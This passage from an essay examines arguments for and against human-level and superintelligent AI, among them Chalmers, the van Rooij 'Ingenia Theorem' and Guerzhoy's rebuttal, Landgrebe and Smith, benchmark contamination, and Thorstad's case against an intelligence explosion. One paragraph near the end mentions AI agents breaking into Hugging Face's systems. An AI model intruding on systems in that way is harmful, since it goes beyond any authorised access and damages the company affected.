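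The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also doubted that a computer could emulate human thought. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, many programmers were trying to produce intelligence by writing explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus objected that human skill does not depend on such rules. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and often could not state one. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be another kind of mechanism, such as a network in which no single part stands for a word or a rule. Today's neural networks are of this kind. The computers that run them follow rules for multiplying numbers, not for driving. Dreyfus's objection was a good one to the AI of his time, but it does not apply to the systems that worry Bengio.

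The logician Selmer Bringsjord argues that AI can never reach the human level because people are super-Turing and AI is Turing-level. A Turing-level machine can compute only what an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could. A super-Turing machine could compute more. For example, it might be able to tell, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved no ordinary computer can do. Bringsjord also argues that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing one, so AI could not improve itself past this limit.

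Chalmers answers that Bringsjord's arguments from Gödel give little reason to think people are super-Turing. If people are, some natural process must make them so, and engineers could use the same process. A Turing-level AI might do this itself, by directing the assembly of a machine from parts that do things it cannot compute. Chalmers also points out that intelligence can vary widely within a computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be Turing-level, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of that class. This last point is his best reply, because it holds whatever physicists discover about the brain.

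Other contributors to the symposium thought that AI would lack something essential, which was understanding for the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, a body for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, and culture for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Awret reads Greenfield and Heylighen as denying both that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. Chalmers replies that engineers can supply whatever is missing. They can give the AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is really understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument, and it still works.

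He is right that none of this makes AI impossible, but it could make AI much more expensive to build. An emulated newborn brain would need something like a childhood. Language models acquire culture more cheaply, by learning from what people have written. They have no bodies, which suggests that a machine can acquire many intellectual skills without one, though perhaps not all.

### The evolutionary argument

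Chalmers offers a second argument that human-level AI is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means. If evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, and much faster, because unlike evolution they can think ahead.

One way to create machine intelligence would be to rerun evolution on a computer, letting simulated creatures compete and breeding from the most intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finish within a year, they estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10^16, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough. Engineers could take shortcuts, such as selecting for intelligence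 alone and not evolving immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

The argument is more promising as a claim about difficulty. If evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence, then the problem can't be extremely hard. But this assumes that what is fairly easy for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and evolution itself provides no evidence for that.

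The argument also assumes that evolution produced intelligence fairly easily. But people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet even if it evolved on only one planet in 10^1,000, so their own existence doesn't show that it was easy. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. A survey of only lottery winners would similarly overstate the chance of winning.

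Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of everyone who exists. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1 per cent of people in the tails world are, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of heads. According to the self-indication assumption, you should also count your own existence as evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even.

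It would be unwise to rest a claim about engineering on the self-indication assumption, even though it strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If the assumption is right, our existence is overwhelming evidence that evolving intelligence is easy, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1,000 times as many observers like us. But the assumption also leads to conclusions that are too strong. Anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must conclude that there certainly are.

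Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved doesn't show how hard it was, so the argument needs other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom find some in other clever animals. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also became clever independently. A crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving intelligence like a crow's from a worm's brain took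 extreme luck, it would be unlikely to have happened several times on one planet.

The evidence does not cover the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence. The worm already had neurons, which evolved only once, so the luck may have come earlier. It may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for instance, have evolved many times, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, which might mean that the last stretch is very hard, or only that the first species to complete it prevents others from following. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human intelligence, just as a chess program could not be scaled up to do a lawyer's work.

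The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires a series of n hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth would have stayed habitable for about 1.1 billion more. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share on which it evolves as early as it did here is therefore about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is about a fifth for seven hard steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

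This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, so a single step could still have been a one-in-10^1,000 fluke. Whether that matters for AI depends on which step it was. A fluke at the origin of life would be no obstacle to engineers, who do not have to start from chemistry. Together, the timing and the clever animals suggest that evolution did not need extraordinary luck once nervous systems existed, which moderately supports the argument.

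Chalmers finds the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but he gives it a secondary role behind emulation because of the selection effect and doubts about the complexity of evolution. This order is right because brains now exist, and scientists can examine them and try to copy them however lucky evolution was.

### Cost, method and time

The existence of brains proves that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, and can run on little power. According to Bengio, a brain uses about 12 watts, while the cluster of 10,000 chips that a developer might have used to train a leading language model in 2023 drew about a million watts. So no law of physics requires human-level intelligence to use a lot of power. But we can't infer from the brain's power use how much people would have to spend on research, chips and failed attempts to build a machine that matches it.

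Brains also don't show which method will work. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and writing the program by hand, and doubts only the last. The choice matters to Bengio's argument because a team that copied a brain in enough detail might produce human-level AI with little theoretical understanding of how it worked, then learn the principles by experimenting on the copy.

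On timing, Chalmers acknowledges that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of so many reasonable predictions should make people more cautious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He based these figures on how far researchers seemed to be from finding the right algorithms, which can't be determined from the fact that brains exist.

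## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built in practice

Someone can accept that the brain is a physical system and still deny that engineers could build a machine to match it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that finding the right program would take far too long. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody could write down the mathematics that such a program would have to follow. If either argument succeeds, Claim 1 could be false even if Hypothesis 1 is true.

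### Intractable problems

As Mole explains in the encyclopedia article *Computational Complexity* (2025), computer scientists measure the difficulty of a task by counting the simple operations it takes. They care most about how fast the count grows as the task gets larger. Comparing every pair of names on a list of 100 takes 4,950 comparisons, and doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Trying every setting of 100 on-off switches takes 2^100 attempts, or about 10^30. A computer making 10^18 attempts per second would need about 40,000 years, or about 41 million years with ten more switches. A problem is intractable if every method of solving it becomes unmanageable in this way as the problem grows.

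Learning from examples can also mean choosing from an enormous number of possible rules. Suppose a program has to learn a rule for accepting or rejecting loan applicants based on ten yes-or-no facts about each one. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible kinds of applicant. The rule can accept or reject each kind, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. That number has 309 digits, and adding an eleventh fact would square it.

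If the program is given the correct decision for 1,000 of the 1,024 kinds, about 17 million rules still fit those examples. For each of the remaining 24 kinds, exactly half of those rules accept and half reject, so the program can only guess. But suppose it is told in advance that the decision depends on just one of the ten facts, and that the bank accepts either everyone for whom that fact is true or everyone for whom it is false. Then only 20 rules are possible, and five well-chosen examples are enough to find the right one. Examples help a program decide new cases only if it already assumes something about the rule, and with a good assumption it may need only a few of them.

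NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Some of them are hard to solve, such as fitting a school's lessons into its rooms without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think that none exists. But they have no proof, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the question as open. Some cases of an NP-hard problem can also be easy. Timetabling is NP-hard in general, but a school with three classes and forty rooms can do it in minutes.

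### Dr. Ingenia's task

To show that building human-like AI is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real company. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as the work requires, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist, and Ingenia only has to find one.

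The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and in any situation a person might choose one of ten. A program that picked at random would behave like a human 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that only slightly. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and define it as follows. Given a size limit K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, find a program A, no longer than K, such that

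Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

Here, s is a situation drawn from D, B(s) is the set of things people might do in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the chance of being right by luck, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat luck. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program in the example needs to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method need not find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible either.

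The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each pairing a string of n ones and zeros with an answer of one or zero. The solver is also told that either some efficient program of at most a given size k always gets the answer right, or no such program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must say which is true. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, despite being so different, because a short program can produce answers that look random to anyone who doesn't have the program, just as a good cipher turns a message into apparent noise. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

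Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

1. Take any example of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin, then a perfect program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no good program exists, because the method would have found one.
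4. This would be a fast way of solving Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara showed to be intractable. So Ingenia has no such method.

They call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They argue that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, reasoning and perception separately, because a fast way of making the parts and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij calls human-level AI "impossible" and mentions people who think it is "only a matter of time", the phrase that Bengio uses. Her claim goes further than the theorem, which is about the time and data required to build such a system and allows that the program exists.

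### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024), who teaches at the University of Toronto, located a flaw in the first step of the proof. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but in the proof it receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer could generate quickly. A method might be good at learning human behaviour and useless for learning those other patterns. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear. The change is easy to miss because the letter D stands for human behaviour in the informal description of the task and for an arbitrary distribution in the proof.

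Van Rooij and colleagues could define AI-by-Learning as the task of learning any such pattern. The proof would then be valid, but it would show only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. It would not rule out a fast method for learning human behaviour.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar. Many of the situations people respond to are natural scenes, which contain objects made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. In terms of the loan example, a method for learning human behaviour does not have to give every rule equal weight.

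Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would imply that learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition programs. One could replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics.

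A defender might answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection of limited difficulty, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy's second example addresses this. The same proof would make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a certain average, yet this is easy to learn for pictures of any size. The objection is therefore decisive against the proof in its present form.

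It also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if Ingenia can't succeed with perfect data and a very low standard, real engineers with messy data and a high standard can't either. But as Guerzhoy notes, they made Ingenia's job harder in another respect by requiring a method that works for any distribution, when real engineers need a method that works for only one.

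### Could someone repair the proof?

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is still far too loose. For example, a computer can quickly generate strings of nonsense that no human would ever produce.

A more promising repair would start from the fact that a person with pen, paper and enough patience can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Human behaviour might therefore include some of the patterns that no fast method can learn, such as the output of a hash function or a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures in practice, since they can hold so little in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps could be part of the data, which might make the procedure much easier to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and a cipher's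 secret key, nobody could learn to predict the output, but this wouldn't count against human-level AI, because people can't guess each other's secret keys either.

Anyone repairing the proof would also have to give a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and account for the inductive biases built into a learning method. The 2012 network could recognise photographs because its designers built in the assumption that a shape means much the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. No learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible patterns, but a method with the right biases can be much better for a particular kind of pattern. A convincing proof would therefore have to show that no biases suit human behaviour, and Guerzhoy knows of no such proof.

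He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he allows that engineers may never find the right biases. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He even thinks someone could conceivably prove a version of their theorem that is really about human behaviour.

Guerzhoy published his paper in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original proof. The same year, van Rooij and Guest restated their position in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning. They cite the 2024 proof as established and do not address Guerzhoy's objection. They wrote in a preprint that AI systems cannot possibly approximate human cognition, but the printed article makes the slightly more careful claim that such systems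 cannot realistically do so in a reliable way across all domains.

Their main worry in that article is about psychology. In a news item from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, the researchers point out that people made tide tables long before they understood what causes tides. Similarly, a program can predict what people will do without explaining why they do it. This is a good reason for psychologists not to treat language models as theories of the mind, but it doesn't count against the models' capability, since a sailor can use a tide table without knowing about the moon's gravity.

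Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he reasons, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or most computer scientists are wrong about NP-hard problems and fast methods for solving them exist. He thinks the second would be easier to believe. This argument is weaker than his first because there are other possibilities. The problem might be intractable in general but manageable in the case of evolution on Earth, which is the same distinction he draws against van Rooij and colleagues. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so it did not solve Ingenia's problem.

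Even if the argument were repaired, Bengio could still answer it, because his own argument requires a machine that outperforms people, not one that imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the feedback can come from whether code runs or a proof passes a checker. This feedback is not a sample of human behaviour, and a program trained on it can find solutions that no person would have thought of.

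### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, first published their case as a book in 2022. They go further than van Rooij and colleagues and claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, however fast computers become. They believe the mind is entirely physical.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence, because computers can only carry out mathematical models. By their definition, a complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, whereas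 two people in conversation form a complex system because what each of them wants and means keeps shifting as they talk.

The argument's mathematical core is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. A gambler tosses a coin each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Across many gamblers, wealth grows by an average of 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 is 1.05. But a gambler who tosses one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6, or 90 per cent, of what she had, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, a typical gambler who started with £100 has about 50p. The average is about £13,000, because a few very lucky gamblers have made fortunes.

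Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic too. A developer can train a system only on past data, and the situations in which it is later used will not come from the same distribution. A low error rate in training therefore does not guarantee good performance in use.

The gambling example does not support this conclusion. The process is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes, so a program could learn both multipliers from past tosses. It could then work out that a gambler should stake only a quarter of her wealth each time. Heads would multiply her total by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each would leave her slightly richer. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity is not what makes those systems hard to learn about. The argument depends on a separate claim, that human life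 contains too few stable regularities for a machine to learn from. That claim can't be wholly true, because people also learn from past experience.

The lack of a guarantee does not prove that a machine would fail. Nobody can guarantee that a new doctor will cope with a disease that was in none of her textbooks, but many doctors do. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. Since they are materialists, they must accept that a physical system can do it. Their case therefore depends on showing that people could never give a machine the same ability.

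### Whether anyone has to model the brain

Defenders of human-level AI sometimes appeal to a theorem that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to actions, then some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training will ever find that network. In the loan example, one of the 2^1,024 rules is certainly correct, but knowing this does not help anyone find it. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem applies to fixed functions, whereas the situations people face are open-ended and keep changing.

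Another objection comes from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, which for him had to be a quantum computer, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, and nobody could obtain these.
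- An exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to the rougher kind of emulation Chalmers has in mind. The third answer is mistaken, because a simulated person who could hold a conversation and do a job would have human-level intelligence even if she predicted her surroundings no better than the original person does.

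More fundamentally, engineers may not have to model the brain at all. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that a perfect model is out of reach with current mathematical techniques, and do not prove that nobody could develop other kinds of theory. He also thinks that perfection may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. He points out that one of their own definitions refers to modelling the functions of the brain, which something other than a brain might perform.

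The programmers who built chess machines that beat grandmasters modelled the game, not a grandmaster's brain, which is as complex a system as any other. Landgrebe and Smith object that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working, since even a partial disturbance such as drunkenness impairs the mind. But this shows only that brains depend on their own parts. A machine with a different design may not need those parts, just as an electric car doesn't need the spark plugs that a petrol car can't run without.

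Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a game with fixed rules is not a complex system, and that most of human life is not like a game. They also count trained neural networks as mathematical models, though huge ones that nobody wrote by hand. In their view, a language model is a partial model of human language, good at grammar but not at everything people do with words. This is a fair description of the early systems. But it concedes that training can produce a useful partial model of a complex system, and no theorem in their paper limits how good such a model can get. Landgrebe and Smith also count the atmosphere as a complex system, and weather forecasters have only a partial model of it, yet their forecasts for tomorrow are usually good enough to plan by.

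In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith add the argument that machines can never acquire practical skills that people use unconsciously, because no suitable training data could exist. But a robot that practises produces its own data, as an apprentice does, even if nobody could write down everything a carpenter knows how to do. This difficulty, too, might only make human-level AI more expensive to build.

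### What benchmarks measure

If no theorem rules out human-level AI, evidence about existing systems becomes more important. Much of it comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers use to score their models. Scores have risen quickly, which many people take as a sign that general intelligence is near. Landgrebe and Smith think the scores are misleading, as do van Rooij and colleagues.

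Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems taken from real software projects. To solve one, a model has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. The best systems reached about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop publishing its results on that set, after its staff found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it came out. This later benchmark includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap.

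Other kinds of test have similar faults. Some commercial models could guess wrong options that had been hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method reliably detects whether test questions have leaked in this way. When developers use one language model to grade another, the grader tends to rate longer answers higher. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

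These defects are real, but some make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. On those problems, the benchmark had understated the model's ability. A score of 80 per cent might therefore be too high because of memorised answers or too low because of bad tests, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

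Landgrebe and Smith also cite Amazon's outages in March 2026 as an example of what can go wrong when companies rely on AI-written code. In a footnote they add that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the models' output. Careful companies also review code written by humans, so the need for review does not distinguish machines from people.

They grant that faulty benchmarks can't establish that an ability is absent, and that models have kept improving, though less dramatically, on tests designed to prevent memorisation. Van Rooij and colleagues are less cautious. They write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Without the theorem to support it, this principle is risky, because its defenders can dismiss any good result by asking for a harder test.

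Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction. They expect machines to fail if evaluators keep supplying material that was not in the training data. Their reason is that machines can't cope with sequences of text that are new to them. The AI-created proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because an AI system that proves something nobody had proved before cannot have copied the proof from its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a stable world with fixed rules, and that their argument was always about open-ended surroundings. That reply would be consistent with their thesis, but they would have to give up the prediction as they state it.

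Work in the open world is a better test of the narrower claim. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were dealing with a real company's systems, which nobody had simplified for them. One break-in does not show that machines can do everything people do, and Landgrebe and Smith could say that computer networks are also governed by rules. But each time they reclassify a task as rule-governed after a machine has done it, their thesis covers less of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

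## Whether machines would go beyond human intelligence

According to Hypothesis 2, a machine that learns as well as a person would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have advantages that brains lack. Bengio needs something slightly stronger for Claim 1, because a superintelligent system is smarter than humans across the board, whereas a machine that generally surpasses people could still be worse than them in some areas.

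### The advantages of being digital

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that a digital mind would have over a biological one, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. In the table, the power figures come from Bengio and the rest from Bostrom.

| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
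|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | As large as a warehouse, or larger |
| Working memory | Four or five items at once | Expandable |
| Power | About 12 watts | About a million watts for 10,000 chips |

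A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, even though processors are ten million times faster than neurons. Billions of neurons work at once, and a computer may need a vast number of steps to do what they do together. The speed advantage matters most for work that must be done in sequence. Bostrom estimates that a brain can perform little more than a hundred consecutive steps a second. Memory is also harder to compare than it appears from the table. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind, because the limit may lie in how the brain is organised.

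Brains use far less power than machines, but Bengio thinks even this comparison may favour machines, because animals could only evolve brains that they could eat enough to power.

The software advantages are more important to Hypothesis 2. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once a program has learned a job, its owner can copy it with everything it has learned. The copies can also learn from one another. In one common training method, each copy works through different examples and calculates small adjustments to the numbers that make up the model. The system then averages these adjustments and applies the result to every copy, so each benefits from all the examples. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise every hour. They would need a common format for what they have learned, which he thinks the first brain emulations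 would lack. He also expects copies with a shared goal to avoid much of the rivalry that slows human organisations.

Copying a program is easy, but each copy needs hardware to run on. In an earlier paper, Sotala therefore counts only the hardware beyond what one human-level mind requires as an advantage. He cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^25 calculations per second for emulating a brain, which is higher than Shulman and Bostrom's. At the top of that range, one emulation would need ten million supercomputers that each perform 10^18 calculations per second, so running copies would be impractical. Today's language models need far less computing power, and companies serve millions of people with copies of the same model. The advantage of copying therefore depends on what kind of human-level AI people build.

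### What a thousand copies could do

Suppose a company has an AI system as good as a competent human biologist, and can afford to run 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. A human biologist works about 40 hours a week. Each copy can work all 168 hours, so at that speed it does 1,680 hours of human work a week, or 42 working weeks. Together the copies do 42,000 weeks of work in one week, which would take one person about 800 years.

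This would be a huge advantage in work the copies could divide among themselves. They could read everything that biologists have published on a disease, check every calculation and follow up hundreds of leads at once. No human could do this, even though no single copy would be cleverer than a competent biologist.

But the copies can't make cells grow faster. Suppose a project would take a person 100 weeks, 90 of them for reading, planning and analysis and 10 for waiting on experiments. If the copies do their share s times faster, the whole project becomes

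1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times faster. However large s is, the project never becomes more than ten times faster, because the 10 weeks of waiting remain. The copies could run many projects side by side, but each would still take at least 10 weeks.

The copies may also share blind spots. Say each has a 1 per cent chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. If their chances were independent, at least one of the 1,000 would almost certainly succeed, since 1 − 0.99^1,000 is more than 99.99 per cent. But if one copy fails because it lacks some concept, the others probably lack it too, and the group's chance could stay close to 1 per cent. Giving the copies different instructions and reading matter would help somewhat. Someone or something would also have to pick out the one good idea from 999 bad ones, which is easy if the idea is a proof that a computer can check but hard if it is a plan for a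 hospital.

Whether the thousand copies count as superintelligent depends on the definition. Bostrom calls a system a speed superintelligence if it thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence if it consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing one, and a quality superintelligence if it is vastly smarter. Chalmers would not count the first kind, because he stipulates that speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks the difference might not matter in the end, because each kind could eventually build the others and so indirectly achieve the same things. For the thousand biologists, this would be true only if they could also learn to design better AI.

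### Chalmers's two steps beyond human level

Chalmers uses two premises to argue that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. The extension premise is that human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The amplification premise is that this AI will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he means within decades. He qualifies both premises with the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a ban.

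He supports the extension premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and developers who train a system can improve the learning method or train for longer. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at reproduction does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect emulation of an ordinary person is still an ordinary person. But even a team that began with emulation could put many fast copies to work on finding a better method.

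Machines might not go beyond human intelligence if it is at or near the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can create. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, and he is right that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the maximum. A better objection is that a system that learns by imitating people might stop improving once it matches them, though this applies less to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

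The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: when designers become more intelligent, the systems they can design become more intelligent in proportion. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, even an infinite number of generations would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent in total. The premise therefore fails if returns diminish quickly enough, and Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

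Bengio needs only the extension premise, because Hypothesis 2 does not specify how far machines would surpass people. A machine could be smarter than every human without surpassing humans by as much as humans surpass mice.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the amplification step, the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim needs extraordinary evidence because growth rarely stays that fast for long. For example, world population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model implied an infinite population by 2026.

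Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Growth is faster in Bostrom's model. People start by doubling a system's capability every 18 months, the system then adds its own research to theirs, and improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before the 18th month is over, and becomes infinite at the end of that month.

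Thorstad thinks improvement will become harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they produced fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so they had to put far more money and labour into it. AI systems that took over the research would also have only the harder ideas left to find.

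He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, as with the biologists waiting for their cells. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, which are unlikely to all become thousands of times faster at once. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

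His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

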